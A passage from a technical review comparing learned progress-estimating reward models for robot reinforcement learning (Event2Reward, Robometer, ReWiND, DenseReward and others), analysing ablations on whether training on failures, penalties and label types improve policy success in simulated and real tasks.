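Some of the errors are so large that a constant guess might do better. If labels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, always answering 0.5 gives an error of 0.25. Robometer's error was 0.468 on the LIBERO part of the DenseReward test. Fang and colleagues list no failures for that part, so missed drops in progress can't explain the error. The scale or the test settings probably don't suit the model. Reporting the errors of a constant guess and of a clock would make such cases easy to spot.

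To separate these causes, researchers could label the same few hundred failures under both rules and test each model on both sets of labels. Because the recordings would be identical, any change in error would come from the definition of progress. Researchers could also mark when objects are dropped in those recordings and measure how often each model's estimate falls, since an estimate that stays flat or rises when a cup hits the floor is wrong under either rule.

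## What failure-trained estimators change in policy learning

An estimator can disagree with another group's labels and still train a good policy, as long as its estimate moves in the right direction at the right moments. To measure what failures contribute, researchers would have to train two estimators that differ only in their failure data, then train policies with each. Most policy experiments compare something else:

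| Experiment | Difference between the compared rewards |
|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, four simulated tasks | Whether failures affect the estimator's training |
| Nie and colleagues, ten simulated tasks | Whether the estimator trained on a large general set of failures |
| Zhao and colleagues, five simulated tasks | Mainly penalties for recognized failures |
| Lee and colleagues, three simulated tasks | Type of score for each attempt |
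| ReWiND, DenseReward and the full Event2Reward | The whole reward |

### The same estimator with and without failures

Nie and colleagues ran the cleanest test, which compared time-based labels with progress comparisons. Every version started from the same estimator, trained on 2,000 successful attempts in the LIBERO simulator. In continued training, some versions also used another 2,559 attempts, made up of 1,720 failures and 839 successes with a stall or setback.

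They then used each version to train policies on four tasks from LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks. A pretrained policy called π0.5 stayed frozen while a small network learned corrections to its actions. After each group of k actions (usually five), the reward was:

R = R_env + γ^k · p_next − p_now

This is the change reward with γ = 0.998, added to R_env, which is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. They trained five policies for each estimator on each task, each for 1.2 million steps, and tested them regularly on 50 episodes.

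| Estimator's continued training | Average success during training | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No estimator, success reward only | 14.9% | 27.1% |
| Successes | 19.6% | 46.1% |
| Successes, half as many clips | 19.1% | 53.0% |
| Successes and preferences between whole attempts | 19.4% | 46.9% |
| Progress comparisons within imperfect attempts | 8.3% | 17.9% |
| Successes and progress comparisons | 36.7% | 74.7% |

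The "half as many clips" version is the best control. Its training batches had the same mix of successes and imperfect attempts as those of the combined version in the last row, but the imperfect attempts did not affect the loss. The combined version beat this control by 17.6 points on average and by 21.7 points at the end.

The reported standard deviations imply 95% intervals of about 6 to 29 points for the average and 1 to 43 points for the end. So the failures very probably helped, but how much is uncertain. The intervals also leave out variation between estimators, because Nie and colleagues trained only one of each kind.

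Some of the gain came from simply having a dense reward. Final success rose from 27.1% to 53.0% with the control estimator and to 74.7% with the combined one, so training on failures accounts for a little under half of the improvement. It accounts for about four fifths of the improvement in average success, which suggests that it mainly made learning faster.

Results on single tasks varied a lot. On one task, the combined version's final success was 52.8% with a standard deviation of 48.6 points, roughly what you would expect if three of the five policies learned the task well and two never learned it.

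### The same failures with less informative labels

The version trained with preferences used the same pool of failures, but its policies did no better than those trained with successes alone. It chose the successful attempt in 95% of held-out pairs, but the reward came from its separate progress output, which didn't have to fall at the right moment.

That output did improve slightly on recordings with unrecovered setbacks. It satisfied 48.6% of the required relations, about midway between the version trained only on successes and the combined version. The improvement apparently wasn't large enough, or in the right places, to help the policies.

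An experiment by Lee and colleagues also suggests that the type of label matters. They trained reward models on simulated attempts at three tasks in the Robomimic benchmark, using three kinds of label: success or failure, a continuous progress score, and a progress score from 1 to 5. Each model then gave a policy one reward per attempt during training. Policies learned almost as fast with either progress model as with the simulator's true success signal, but much more slowly with the model trained on success or failure labels.

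Lee and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the resulting policy. This is much stronger than the 0.40 in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, which left out most of the poor estimators. Lee and colleagues included some very poor reward models, because they tested an untrained model and checkpoints from different stages of training. Offline accuracy may therefore help rule out bad estimators but be too imprecise to choose among good ones.

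Neither experiment compares real failures with edited successes. Nie and colleagues left Event2Reward's reversed and repeated clips out of the ablation, and these clips don't have falling progress labels even in the full system. ReWiND's rewound clips, whose progress labels do fall, might therefore have produced part of the same gain without any recorded failures.

### What a large general set of failures adds

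The full Event2Reward system trains on failures in two stages. It first learns from tens of thousands of attempts by many robots, then adapts to the target tasks with a much smaller set. To test the value of the first stage, Nie and colleagues skipped it and trained policies on the ten tasks of LIBERO-Object.

| Adaptation attempts, all tasks | Final success, without large set | Final success, with large set | Gain in average success during training (95% interval) |
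|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 70.1% | 72.2% | 3.4 points (−2.5 to 9.2) |
| 40 | 64.5% | 67.0% | 4.1 points (−0.6 to 8.9) |

Both intervals include zero, and training with the large set also used 10,000 more updates. When the policies trained for 300,000 steps instead of 200,000, the final gains were somewhat larger, at 4.4 and 6.2 points. But two of the ten tasks produced nearly all of the 6.2-point gain.

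Policies trained with only the success reward reached 47.4% on these tasks. The full system gained 24.8 points over that baseline, and 22.7 of those points remained without the large set. Of the 40 adaptation attempts, 25 contained a stall, a setback or a failure to progress further. A developer interested in a particular task should probably start by annotating a few imperfect attempts at it.

However, both versions adapted to these imperfect attempts, so the experiment doesn't show how much the attempts contributed. The four-task ablation suggests that they matter, but Nie and colleagues didn't repeat it with the full system.

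### Adding penalties for recognized failures

Zhao and colleagues used failures in another way, by subtracting penalties when their model recognized a mistake. Their reward after each chunk of 50 actions was:

r = A_now − A_before + d·T − p_type − d·p_out

A is estimated progress, T is the estimated chance of success, and d is 1 at the end of the episode and 0 otherwise. The term p_type penalizes faulty actions, such as losing a grasp, and p_out penalizes leaving task conditions unmet at the end.

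They trained policies on five RoboTwin tasks with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and tested each one on 100 fixed scenes.

| Reward | Average success |
|---|---|
| No further training | 38.0% |
| Simulator's success signal | 40.8% |
| Learned success estimate | 38.6% |
| Learned progress and success estimates | 40.0% |
| Learned progress and success estimates, with failure penalties | 50.6% |

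All three learned rewards came from models trained on many failures. The model without penalties also learned from falling progress labels and estimated progress accurately, but its policies were no better than those trained with the simulator's success signal. An accurate estimator trained on failures therefore does not guarantee a better policy.

One reason may be that these episodes contained few decisions. The policy chose 50 actions at a time and episodes lasted at most 400 steps, so it made no more than eight decisions per episode, and it was easier to work out which one led to success. LIBERO-10 episodes lasted up to 520 steps with five actions per decision, so they had up to 104 decisions for a progress estimate to evaluate.

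The penalties probably caused the 10.6-point gain over the learned reward without them. The model that also recognized failures was slightly worse at estimating progress, so better progress estimates can't explain the gain. But Zhao and colleagues never trained a policy with that model but without the penalties, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the penalties' effect.

The penalties had a surprisingly large effect for their size. Each type of faulty action subtracts at most 0.025 and counts only once per episode. The faulty-action penalties can't exceed 0.10 in total, and the penalty for unmet conditions can't exceed 0.05. A successful attempt earns about 2, half from progress and half from the success estimate. If an attempt ends halfway and the model detects one faulty action and one unmet condition with 90% confidence, its total falls from 0.50 to about 0.43.

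The gain was also concentrated in two tasks. Success rates were 24 points higher than with the simulator's success signal on adjusting a bottle and 15 points higher on pressing a stapler, but only about 3 points higher on average across the other three tasks. The policies with penalties trained for up to 960,000 steps on the bottle and 480,000 on the stapler, but only 192,000 on each of the other tasks. Zhao and colleagues list these budgets only for the runs with penalties, so it is unclear whether the other policies trained for as long.

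With 500 test scenes per reward, chance variation in testing is unlikely to explain the difference between 40.0% and 50.6% by itself. But each result comes from a single training seed, so variation between training runs is still a serious alternative explanation. A good next step would be to repeat the bottle and stapler tasks with several seeds.

Zhao and colleagues also used the failure labels without any reward. They found the actions that most often went wrong, then trained the policy on matching segments of successful demonstrations. Average success was 46.2%, against 39.6% with randomly chosen segments. In a separate test on two real tasks, they trained a policy on recordings of operators correcting its mistakes. It succeeded 7 percentage points more often than one trained on ordinary demonstrations, but with 100 trials per policy the difference could easily be chance.

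### Gains from whole systems

The largest improvements come from comparisons between complete systems:

| System | Reward | Compared with | Test | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | Estimate at every step, plus 200 for success | Video-Language Critic | 8 simulated tasks, 3 seeds | 40% → 79% |
| ReWiND | Estimate at every step, plus 125 for success | Policy before training | 5 real tasks | 12% → 68% |
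| DenseReward | Estimate minus 1 per action chunk | Same reward without the estimate | Real cup stacking, 10 trials | 60% → 80% |
| DenseReward | Estimate minus 1 per action chunk | Same reward without the estimate | Real ball placing, 10 trials | 40% → 70% |
| Event2Reward | Success reward plus change in estimate | Success reward only | 40 simulated tasks, 5 seeds | 44.4% → 62.5% |
| Event2Reward | Success reward plus change in estimate | Robometer | 3 real insertion tasks, 180 trials | 37.8% → 60.0% |
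| Event2Reward | Success reward plus change in estimate | Robometer | 3 other real tasks, 180 trials | 81.7% → 90.0% |

Zhang and colleagues report an interquartile mean for the simulated tasks, which ignores the best and worst quarters of the results. They chose the eight tasks because the policy behaved reasonably on them before training. On the real robot, they found that ReWiND didn't help a policy that confidently performed the wrong task.

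Fang and colleagues trained policies only with their full estimator, as did Zhang and colleagues, so neither result isolates the effect of the negatives. The DenseReward results on real robots are also uncertain. Across the two tasks combined, there were 10 successes in 20 trials without the estimate and 15 in 20 with it. If the true success rates were equal, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in five.

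Fang and colleagues also added DenseReward's estimates to the success reward in LIBERO and trained policies with PPO. They scaled the estimates so that their total couldn't be much more than the reward for success. Performance was "competitive or improved", but the only baseline was the success reward alone.

In a simpler test, Fang and colleagues had a simulated robot try 28 small actions at each step and carry out the one with the highest estimate. The gripper's minimum distance from the object averaged 0.229 with DenseReward and 0.267 with RoboReward 4B. But this measures how well the estimator guides the approach, and most of the failures in its training data can only happen later.

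Nie and colleagues tested a real robot on inserting a plug, a memory module and an Ethernet connector after 30 minutes of training. Robometer also raised the success rate above the 23.3% reached with the success reward alone. In one additional run per method, the robot learned to insert the plug ten times in a row after 15 minutes with Event2Reward and about 45 minutes without it.

In another comparison of whole systems, Lee and colleagues tested RoboReward 8B on a real robot. Policies learned better with its scores than with those of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general-purpose robotics model, but worse than with human scores.

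### Other explanations for these gains

The four-task ablation showed that a denser reward can help even if the estimator has never trained on a failure. Comparisons with a success-only reward, including the 18-point gain across 40 LIBERO tasks, therefore can't measure the value of training on failures.

The bonus for success matters too, especially with a level reward. In ReWiND's simulated tasks, an episode lasts at most 128 steps and the estimate is at most 1, so a robot can't earn more than 128 without succeeding, and the bonus of 200 always makes finishing worthwhile. On the real robot, keeping the estimate at 0.9 for all 250 steps would earn 225 before discounting. That exceeds the bonus of 125, so discounting has to help make finishing the better choice.

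The bonus alone doesn't explain ReWiND's simulated results, because the other methods received it too and policies trained with only the bonus had almost no success. ReWiND's lead over Video-Language Critic could come from rewinding, but also from its larger training set, paraphrased instructions or different network.

DenseReward's real-robot reward avoids the hovering problem differently. Until the robot succeeds, it receives the progress estimate minus 1 for each action chunk, so hovering at 0.9 gives it −0.1 per chunk. But if the estimate were wrongly close to 1 throughout, the robot would have almost no incentive to finish quickly.

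Robo-Dopamine's lower scores may also partly reflect less adaptation to the target task. It received only one demonstration per task, following its usual procedure. Nie and colleagues adapted Event2Reward and Robometer with the same attempts, which makes the comparison between those two fairer.

Event2Reward and Robometer both trained on many failures, so Event2Reward's lead doesn't show how much training on failures helps. Event2Reward also has a newer vision-language model of similar size, receives a picture of the finished task, and was trained on about 20,000 hours of video, more than three quarters of it showing people. The four-task ablation is better evidence about the labels because all its versions started from the same model.

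### When a falling estimate punishes a useful detour

Training an estimator to lower its output creates the opposite risk, that it will do so when the robot is doing something useful. Suppose a robot puts a cup down for ten steps to get a better grip, then picks it up again. Progress should arguably stay at 0.6 throughout, but the estimator treats this as a drop and outputs 0.4 until the robot has the cup again. The cost depends on the reward:

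| Reward | Cost of the false fall |
|---|---|
| Change in estimate, γ = 0.99 | −0.204 on the first step, repaid later |
| Estimate at every step | 2.0 in total before discounting, never repaid |
| Penalty for a recognized failure | At most 0.025, never repaid |
| One score at the end | None, if the final score is correct |

With the change reward, the false fall in estimated progress cancels out of the discounted total, as does a real but temporary loss of progress. The robot still receives the penalty immediately and the offsetting reward ten steps later. Early in training, it may rarely complete the regrasp. When it doesn't, the offsetting reward comes at the end of the episode and may be credited to an unrelated action.

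The level reward has no such protection. A loss of 2.0 is small compared with ReWiND's success bonus of 200, but if the bonus were small or the robot rarely reached it, the robot might keep a poor grip instead of correcting it.

None of these policy experiments directly measured false falls. Nie and colleagues tested whether estimates were lower after unrecovered setbacks than before them, but an estimator whose output fell steadily during every attempt would get a perfect score on that test. Their combined estimator led to better policies on all four tasks, so the benefit of training on failures outweighed any harm from false falls. That may not hold on tasks where a robot often has to put something down and change its grip.

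The best available figure on false alarms comes from Zhao and colleagues, whose model was correct about 89% of the time when it named a type of failure in a test attempt. Some of the other 11% were probably real failures that it mislabeled, but others may have been ordinary behavior. To limit the harm from false alarms, the reward requires high confidence over two consecutive chunks and caps the total penalty.

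Their reward doesn't cancel the penalty when the robot recovers, although the model also predicts recovery. A robot that loses its grip and then finishes the task therefore gets slightly less reward than one that never slipped. This may be reasonable if clean execution matters, but cancelling the penalty after a recovery would be safer if the only goal is to finish.

DenseReward seems more likely to penalize useful pauses and retries. Its labels decay after a missed grasp, and its prompt lists stopped motion as an irreversible failure. A robot that pauses to line up two cups could therefore lose reward at every chunk until it moves again. Success on cup stacking still rose in the small test by Fang and colleagues, so any such penalty didn't prevent learning there.

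A failure-trained estimator can make policy learning worse even after it is adapted to the tasks. Nie and colleagues adapted Robometer with 200 attempts at the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, 125 of them imperfect. Policies trained with its estimates succeeded 56.4% of the time across those tasks, compared with 66.4% for policies trained with the success reward alone.

They didn't examine whether false rises or false falls were responsible. Robometer's estimate may fluctuate because it receives up to eight frames from the attempt so far, and the selection changes as the attempt gets longer. A change reward would turn each fluctuation into a small reward or penalty.

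A direct test would use a task that the robot can finish only by putting an object down and grasping it differently. Researchers could train policies with two estimators that differ only in their failure data and count how often each policy regrasps. If policies trained with the failure-trained estimator regrasped less and succeeded less often, false falls in estimated progress would be a likely cause. Researchers could then check the recorded estimates to see whether those falls happened when the robot let go.
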